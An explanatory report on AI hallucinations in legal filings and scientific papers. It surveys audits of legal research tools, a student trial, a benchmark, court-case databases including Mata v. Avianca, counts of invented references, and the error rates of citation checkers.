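Under this assumption, the rate for Lexis+ AI would fall from 17% to about 4%, so the objection could be right about that tool. Westlaw's rate would not fall, because its tool did worse on the easy questions than on the others. These estimates are rough because there were only 20 easy questions. A tool that hallucinated on one easy question in ten would still have about a 12% chance of answering all 20 without an error.

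The main limit of these results is their age, since they describe the products as they were between March and May 2024. The researchers noticed answers changing even during the study, especially from Lexis+ AI, and their results do not cover the second version that LexisNexis released afterwards. A vendor can correct the published errors without removing their cause, so Magesh and colleagues have kept a random half of the questions private for future tests. Newer general-purpose models with web search still made many errors on HalluHard's legal questions, but those models do not search the Lexis or Westlaw databases.

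The researchers declare no conflicts of interest, though one of them, Christopher Manning, advises several companies that work with language models.

### A trial with law students

A chatbot's hallucination does harm only if it ends up in a lawyer's work. Lawyers can check answers before using them, but Magesh and colleagues point out that checking every statement and citation uses up much of the time the tool was supposed to save. A controlled trial can measure both the errors in the finished work and the time it took.

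In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the first randomized trial of retrieval tools and reasoning models in legal work. Upper-level students at two American law schools completed six kinds of legal task, such as drafting a persuasive letter or analyzing a complaint. The researchers assigned them to use Vincent AI (a retrieval tool from the legal publisher vLex), OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview, or no AI.

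Vincent AI and o1-preview both significantly improved the quality of the students' work. They also raised productivity on five of the six tasks, with statistically significant gains of between 50% and 130%. Schwarcz and colleagues report that Vincent AI did not increase hallucinations. They credit o1-preview with deeper analysis but make no similar claim about its hallucinations, which suggests that the students who used it handed in more of them. They conclude that a system combining retrieval with a reasoning model might do better than either alone.

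"No more hallucinations" is a comparison with students who had no AI and who also make mistakes, so it does not mean that the work was free of them. A trial of this size would also have trouble detecting a modest increase. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* reports that the March 2025 preprint had 127 students. If each had completed all six tasks, with a third of the work under each condition, there would be 254 pieces of work per condition. If five of the pieces written without AI and ten of those written with a retrieval tool contained a hallucination, the rate would have doubled from 2% to 4%, but chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size.

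The University of Minnesota and University of Michigan law schools and two law firms, Fredrikson & Byron and Robins Kaplan, paid for the trial. OpenAI and vLex gave the students free access to their products but contributed no money. Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* cites the trial in a discussion of AI hallucinations and gives the number of students as 137. Clio has since bought vLex and sells the tool as Vincent by Clio.

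The trial is better evidence than the audit of what happens when people use these tools, but it covers a narrower group. Students in an experiment may check more carefully than busy lawyers, or may lack the experience to notice that a rule sounds wrong. Both products date from 2024, and o1-preview is several generations behind OpenAI's current models.

### Specialist tools against ChatGPT and lawyers

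In 2024, the obvious alternative to a legal research tool was a chatbot that answered without looking up sources. By 2025, ChatGPT searched the web by default, so vendors of specialist tools had to show that their own databases added something. *VLAIR* (2025), a report by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, compares three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and with lawyers working without generative AI.

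Six large law firms contributed to the set of 200 questions and reference answers, choosing questions typical of private practice. Vals AI collected the tools' answers in July 2025. A US law firm supplied the lawyers, who had two weeks and could use any research tool that did not involve generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians then scored each answer without knowing who or what had produced it. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and clarity and presentation for 10%.

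The four AI products got overall scores between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers got 69%. On accuracy alone, the specialist tools averaged 80%, the same as ChatGPT. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) puts the lawyers' accuracy at 71%. The specialist tools did better on sources, averaging 76% against ChatGPT's 70%, so access to a legal database improved citations but not accuracy.

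Accuracy scores fell for omissions as well as for false statements, and evaluators could give partial credit. An average of 80% could therefore come from 80 perfect answers and 20 worthless ones, or from 100 answers that each left something out. Vals AI thinks this affected the lawyers in particular, because they wrote shorter answers that often omitted parts of the reference answer. The lawyers had fewer scores of zero than the AI products, which may matter more to a lawyer choosing between the two than the average does.

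The scoring also sometimes gave ChatGPT partial credit for answering from memory. On eight questions, ChatGPT reported that it could not find a particular judgment or law, but it often answered anyway from what it had learned in training. Magesh and colleagues would have graded a correct but uncited answer as incomplete and an incorrect one as a hallucination.

Vals AI made the search easier by indicating which jurisdiction to search for each question, such as federal case law. Sources from the wrong place or court were among the main causes of error in the 2024 audit, so this hint probably prevented some mistakes that lawyers would meet in practice. Scores averaged 14 points lower on questions that covered more than one jurisdiction, though there were only 14 such questions. Every participant had trouble with a request to survey the law of all 50 states. Counsel Stack timed out, Alexi summarized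 a secondary source instead of looking up each state's law, and ChatGPT and the lawyers gave correct answers with weak sources.

The largest vendors are missing from the results. According to LawSites, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis chose not to take part and gave no reason. Thomson Reuters had entered CoCounsel in an earlier Vals AI study of other legal tasks, such as extracting information from documents. vLex agreed to have Vincent AI tested but withdrew before publication, saying the benchmark was not designed for enterprise tools.

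Vals AI lets any vendor withdraw its product before the results come out. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. If vendors tend to withdraw when they do badly, the average published score is higher than the average for all the products tested. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer. Blind scoring guards against favoritism in the grading but can't correct for withdrawals. The published results include neither company whose tools Magesh and colleagues audited, so they don't show whether Lexis+ AI or the Westlaw tool has improved since 2024.

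## Records of fabrication in real use

The legal audits tested tools on questions that researchers chose. Court rulings and published papers record cases where people relied on AI in their own work and missed an error before filing or publishing. They show that fabrications reach judges and readers, but they don't directly measure how often a model fabricates.

### How a case enters the court database

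In 2025, Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who teaches at HEC Paris, started *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court rulings on AI errors. It includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated material. An accusation by the other side is usually not enough, although the database includes some decisions in which a party alleged AI use and the court did not confirm it. Most entries concern invented citations, and others concern false quotations or real cases misdescribed in filings.

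An error appears in the database only if the person filing the document misses it, the judge or the other side notices it, the judge writes about it, and Charlotin finds the ruling. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin uses referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and that his coverage is best for the United States, where court information is easier to get. Even there, many state trial court decisions never reach a searchable database, as the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy notes in *"AI Hallucination Cases," from Courts All Over the World* (2025).

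The database has grown quickly:

| Date | Cases worldwide |
|---|---|
| May 18, 2025 | 87 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 |

The number of new cases may be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) also reported a fall in the second and third quarters, but probably from the same data.

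Recent quarters look smaller than they are because Charlotin finds some rulings months later. The November total includes 1,390 cases from 2026 (the sum of the four quarterly figures) and 944 from earlier years. On May 17 the database had 1,455 cases. If these included all 944 older ones, 511 were from 2026. By November, it had roughly 690 cases from January 1 to May 17, assuming that the quarterly figures go by the date of the ruling and that rulings are spread evenly within a quarter. On these assumptions, about 25% of those 690 cases were missing in May. If 15% of the third quarter's cases were still missing in November, that quarter's total would be about 440, and the fall from the second quarter would disappear.

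### Who filed the errors, and with which tools

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analyzed a copy of the database from October 12, 2026. Of the 1,492 US cases, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. Cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026. Self-represented people are also the majority in a separate British list kept by the barrister Matthew Lee. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) classifies 64% of his 100 entries as involving self-represented people and 18% as involving lawyers or law firms, with the rest mixed or unclear. He knew of two or three British cases in February 2025 and expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now. His list includes suspected and disputed incidents, so an entry doesn't prove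 that anyone used AI.

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn looked up the law firms in 114 US cases decided up to October 2025. About 90% of the firms were solo practices or had 25 or fewer lawyers. This doesn't show that lawyers in small firms are more careless, because nobody has compared that figure with such firms' share of all court filings. Lawyers in small firms may also have fewer colleagues to catch a mistake and less access to paid databases.

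The AI tool involved is usually unknown. In Vaquill's count, 466 of the 587 entries for lawyers list it as "Implied" or "Unidentified", and only 117 name one. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, 14 mention Claude, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers, such as Westlaw, Lexis or CoCounsel. ChatGPT may lead only because more people use it. The entries naming legal products confirm that the errors found in audits of those tools also reach courts. In *Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, and the federal appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal companies.

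Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* cites an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. In the Stanford and Yale audit, most hallucinations were instead mistakes about real documents. The difference is partly due to the tools, since most of those named in the database are general chatbots, and probably also to detection, since an invented case is much easier to catch than a misdescribed one.

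### *Mata v. Avianca*

In *Mata v. Avianca*, fabricated cases survived several chances to catch them, according to Charlotin's entry, which summarizes and quotes the court's order of June 22, 2023. Two lawyers were representing a client with a personal injury claim against the airline Avianca, which asked the court to dismiss the claim. The lawyers' research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, so they used ChatGPT to find precedents for their reply. The reply cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, complete with quotations and internal citations.

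Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the cases. The two lawyers who had cited them stood by them and submitted what they presented as copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written those too, and they contained more false citations. A model that invents a case can also invent its text, so asking the same model for the source does not confirm that the case exists.

Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found bad faith, citing "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court". He penalized the lawyers for failing to check the cases and for defending them after others had questioned them, as well as for the initial error. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes the order's statement that "a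 fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

Later courts have also considered what lawyers did after someone raised the problem. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. According to Vaquill, the median sum in US cases involving lawyers is $3,000, which includes both fines and awards of legal fees. The largest is $110,204.38. Only 116 of the database's 587 entries record a professional sanction, so the total is a poor guide to how many lawyers courts have disciplined.

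In November 2026, the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from representing clients before it for two years. According to The Irish Times' *Lawyer barred from European court over 'numerous' errors in submissions* (2026), she had cited nonexistent cases, nonexistent paragraphs of real judgments, and real cases that contradicted her argument. The court said a "cursory" search of its database would have revealed many of the errors.

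*AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Dechert, describes a Mississippi federal judge's order that cited a nonexistent appellate decision, quoted invented passages of a state law and attributed statements to fictitious people. A law clerk had used an AI tool. An appeals court took the judge off the case in October 2026.

Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a $440,000 report to the Australian government after admitting that it had used generative AI on the report, which contained several errors, as Willison (2025) noted on his blog.

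### Invented references in published papers

Researchers who count invented references in scientific papers can check every paper in a defined set, so unlike Charlotin, they can report a share rather than only a count.

GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, checked the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. It found invented citations in 53 of them, about 1.1%, according to *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026). All the papers had passed peer review. GPTZero has a commercial interest in the problem, but academic studies have found similar shares in neighboring fields. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three language technology conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers cited at least one work that does not exist, and half of those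 papers appeared at EMNLP 2025. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) breaks the results down by year.

The largest study, by Topaz and others in *The Lancet*, covers about 2.5 million biomedical papers with 125.6 million references. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports that the study found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The table converts figures such as "one paper in 458" to percentages.

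| Papers | Share with at least one invented reference |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 1.1% |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024 | 0.28% |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2025 | 2.59% |
| Biomedical papers, 2023 | 0.04% |
| Biomedical papers, 2025 | 0.22% |
| Biomedical papers, early 2026 | 0.36% |

The share rose about ninefold in a year at the language conferences and tenfold in biomedicine from 2023 to early 2026. The size of the share is much less certain than the fact that it is rising. The same review describes a study by Zhao and others that also covers about 2.5 million papers, from four collections, and estimates that about 147,000 hallucinated citations appeared in 2025 alone. That is 36 times the number Topaz and colleagues found over the whole period they studied. The two studies cover different literatures and use different methods, and at least part of the gap must come from differences in what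 counts as an invented reference.

### How citation checkers err

No one can look up 125 million references by hand, so these counts depend on software, which makes mistakes. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger built HALLMARK to measure those mistakes. It contains 2,526 reference records. Some describe real papers, mostly from machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The others are false in one of 14 ways, such as having an invented title, a real title with another paper's authors, or an identification number (DOI) that leads nowhere.

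A checker can fail by missing a false reference or by flagging a real one. The first two columns of figures are results from HALLMARK, and the last is calculated for a collection in which one reference in 1,000 is false.

| Checker | False references flagged | Real references flagged | Flags to review for each false reference found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the DOI only | 22% | 4% | about 200 |
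| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | about 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | about 180 |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | about 490 |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | about 490 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | about 770 |
| Reference-checking program, then Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% | about 40 |

If 100 of 100,000 references are false, Sonnet 4.6 flags about 92 of them, along with about 16,100 (16.1%) of the 99,900 real ones. A reviewer therefore has to check roughly 16,200 flags to find 92 false references. Even this assumes far more false references than Topaz and colleagues found in biomedicine, where about one in 31,000 was fabricated. When false references are that rare, the number of flags to review depends almost entirely on the error rate on real references.

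With database search, GPT-5.1 caught more false references but also flagged more real ones. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one search returned no match, even though a single database can easily lack a real paper. The combination in the last row avoids this by sending the model only the references that the program can't settle. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger developed the program alongside the test, so they treat its result as an upper limit on what to expect elsewhere.

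Most of the language models also flagged real papers as fabricated because they were published after the models' training data ended. When the researchers reminded a model of its cutoff date, it flagged fewer recent papers, mostly because it declined to judge them. This error can make fabrication appear to rise when it hasn't, because papers written in 2026 cite more recent work than papers written in 2024, and a checker with a fixed cutoff will flag more of their references.

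Human review removes most of these false alarms. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, software flagged 464 candidates, and reviewers confirmed only 30 as hallucinated. Those 30 appeared in 14 papers, including seven in one paper. The reviewers were deliberately conservative, so they probably missed some. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, used an automatic checker on its 2026 submissions and rejected papers with confirmed hallucinations, but reported a significant rate of false alarms.

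Reviewers also need to agree on what to count. One of the 30 references had the right title and conference but got every author wrong. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger found that the ranking of checkers changes depending on whether a real work with inaccurate details counts as a hallucination, and conferences have not agreed on a rule. HALLMARK tests only whether a reference describes a real publication correctly, so misgrounded citations pass. None of these counts include them.

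Checking legal citations is no easier. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, working as an agent that could look things up, found 84.4% of the errors, but only about 41% of its flags were correct. The 41% is calculated from its F1 score of 55.0%, which combines the two percentages. It took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt.

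### From counts to rates

The number of recorded cases depends on how many documents people write with AI, how many citations each contains, how often the model invents a citation, how often users miss it, and how often someone catches and records it. The count can therefore rise even as the model improves, as in the hypothetical example below.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings drafted with AI | 100,000 | 400,000 |
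| Citations per filing | 10 | 15 |
| Share of citations the model invents | 2% | 1% |
| Invented citations in drafts | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Share that users miss | 10% | 10% |
| Invented citations filed | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Share that ends up on record | 5% | 10% |
| Recorded invented citations | 100 | 600 |

The rate per citation halves, and the share of drafts with at least one invented citation falls from about 18% to 14% if errors are independent, but the recorded count still rises sixfold. A falling count is just as ambiguous. If users in a third year missed 5% of the invented citations instead of 10%, and nothing else changed, the count would halve without any improvement in the model. Better models may have caused the decline that Charlotin sees in 2026, but sanctions and publicity could also have caused it by making people check more.

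At least two of these quantities have been rising. Hicks cites a Law360 survey in which 96% of law students working at firms in summer 2026 used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Newer models also write more citations per document, according to *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. The center's researchers gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations.

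Those results also suggest that wider use alone did not cause the rise in court cases. The early GPT-4o models hallucinated far fewer citations than GPT-3.5, but the improvement did not continue, and GPT-5.1's rate was 6.57%. Documents in the experiment averaged about ten citations. At that length, about half of GPT-5.1's drafts would contain at least one hallucinated citation if errors were independent, and fewer would if errors cluster. The models in the Stanford retest rarely invented academic references, but that test covered later models and a different kind of citation. Rulings also come months after the filings they discuss, so the 2026 cases partly reflect models from 2025.

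Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* estimates a rate of one documented hallucination per 41,000 US cases. It divides the roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023 by the more than 955 American cases then in Charlotin's database. Clio, which sells legal AI tools, adds that the true number of hallucinations is almost certainly higher because the database includes only those that someone caught. The calculation also includes many lawsuits that never involved a brief written with AI. If only 1% of the lawsuits did, the rate among those would be about one in 400.

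To estimate how often fabrications get past users, researchers would need a random sample of filings, a check of every citation in them, and a record of which filings involved AI. Measuring how often the model itself fabricates would also require the drafts from before anyone corrected them, and the companies that run the tools hold most of those.

The studies of scientific papers have a reliable count of papers but not of papers written with AI. Still, they put a limit on how much of the increase in invented references wider use of AI can explain. The share of biomedical papers with an invented reference was about ten times as high in early 2026 as in 2023. Wider use alone could account for that only if the share of authors who used AI for their references also rose tenfold. Because that share can't exceed 100%, it must then have been no more than about 10% in 2023. If it was higher, authors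 were checking less or the AI systems they used were inventing more references per paper.
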